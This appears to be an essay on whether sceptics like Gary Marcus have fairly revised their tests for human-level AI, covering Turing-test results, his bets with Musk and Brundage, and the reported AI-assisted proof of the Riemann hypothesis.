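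In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, according to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, Chen's group treats such conversation as the lowest of three levels of evidence. The second level is expert achievements, such as olympiad gold medals, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. The group thinks leading models have reached the first two levels.

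Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that programs can pass the Turing test by exploiting "superficial conversational cues" and the gullibility of judges. Marcus had already given up on that test by 2014, when he proposed one in which an AI would watch a film and explain what was going on. He did so long before the GPT-4.5 result that Chen's group cites, so the change was a correction rather than an excuse made after a defeat.

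He later turned the film test into part of a bet. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered Musk $100,000 in 2022 if AI could do at least three of five things in 2029:

- explain a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

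Wadhwa (2022), who matched the stake, thought the bet was fair and provocative. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. This requirement made the bet harder for him to lose, but he marked and dated the change, and the requirement follows from the word "general".

Marcus's bet with Brundage at the end of 2024 set a much higher bar than his 2022 test. An ordinary adult who can cook would pass the 2022 test by managing the film, the novel and the kitchen. The bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, requires a system to do eight of ten tasks, so it must do at least two of the four that Marcus and Brundage describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans.

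In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters in January 2025 gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning the new bet, but gave AI a 96 percent chance of doing more than two of his original five tasks before 2030. The gap is partly due to the original tasks' later deadline. Marcus would be avoiding refutation only if he used the new, harder list to replace the old one. If AI does three of the original five tasks in 2029, he can't fairly reply that it hasn't made a Nobel-calibre discovery.

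His comments on mathematics changed more quickly. In early 2026 he and his co-authors played down AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing that some stay open "due to relative obscurity rather than depth". In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's "use of brute force in a special-purpose way".

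Marcus could no longer explain AI's success by the obscurity of the problem, and anyone who had thought that AI could solve only neglected problems should count the Riemann proof as a failed prediction. He now argues that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and biology and business have nothing comparable. If he is right, AI should not soon make equally large leaps in those fields, so his new explanation could be proved wrong. He also cites his 2024 prediction that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other subjects. His explanation is closer to the astronomers' extra planet than to a change of wording, though he should add a date and a way to measure such leaps.

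People who fear AI should be equally careful about what the proof confirms. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, before the proof, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035. But the proof directly shows only that AI has become extremely good at mathematics, and the claim that danger will follow is a separate prediction.

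The proof also made a claim about AI's limits out of date. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler. His explanation pointed to the remedy of checking proofs in Lean, which rejects filler. Since Buzzard was describing AI as it stood in July, he can say that AI is now able to create such a proof without redefining anything.

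In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. Marcus says the Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard a formal proof, which a computer can check, as the gold standard, but suggest that the flood of AI-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to a new ideal. Their proposal therefore raises the standard just after AI met the old one.

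Using the new standard to deny that the Riemann hypothesis is settled would be an escape, because there is no longer any reason to look for a counterexample. But the standard is reasonable as a statement of what mathematicians want from a proof, and many of them made the same complaint in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem about maps. Number theorists could even test whether AI meets the standard by studying an AI's explanation of the proof for some months and then trying to reconstruct the argument without it. If they succeeded, AI would have met the new standard too.

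The hardest objection to test is that language models only approximate intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could also sort photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The point is correct, but on its own it doesn't rule out any behaviour. An AI could cure every disease and still be called an approximation. To make the objection testable, its proponents have to name either a task that an approximation can't do or something that examiners would find inside a system that truly reasons.

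The same essay also makes claims that researchers can test. It describes models as lacking persistent goals, struggling with long tasks, and giving confident verdicts on news sources when the evidence conflicts, whereas people tend to hold back. If a new model overcomes these limitations, that should count against the essay's thesis.

### A revision done well

The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes a good example of how to change a criterion. One of the ten tasks was to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge was set up.

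The old wording has at least two faults. A sceptic could always ask for another proof, however many an AI had converted. A paper may also rely on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody has yet put into formal language, so a failure might reflect gaps in the library more than the AI's ability.

After Litt discussed the problem with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original task, Marcus and Brundage published a new criterion. Judges should test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it succeeds if it converts all of them. The papers may quote only theorems and definitions that are in formal libraries, or that a reader could trace to those libraries within a limited number of extra pages.

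The prediction that AI won't be able to do this by the end of 2027 is now wrong if a system converts 20 out of 20, and right if the best system manages only 19. The sceptic can't ask for a twenty-first. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the change in public, three years before the deadline. The change also made the task easier for AI, so the sceptic accepted a greater risk of losing.

The pass mark is still strict. If the AI's results on the papers are independent, an AI that converts 95 percent of such papers has a 36 percent chance of getting all 20 right, and one that converts 99 percent has an 82 percent chance. Marcus and Brundage left the limit on extra pages "TBA", so the judges should set it before anyone chooses the papers.
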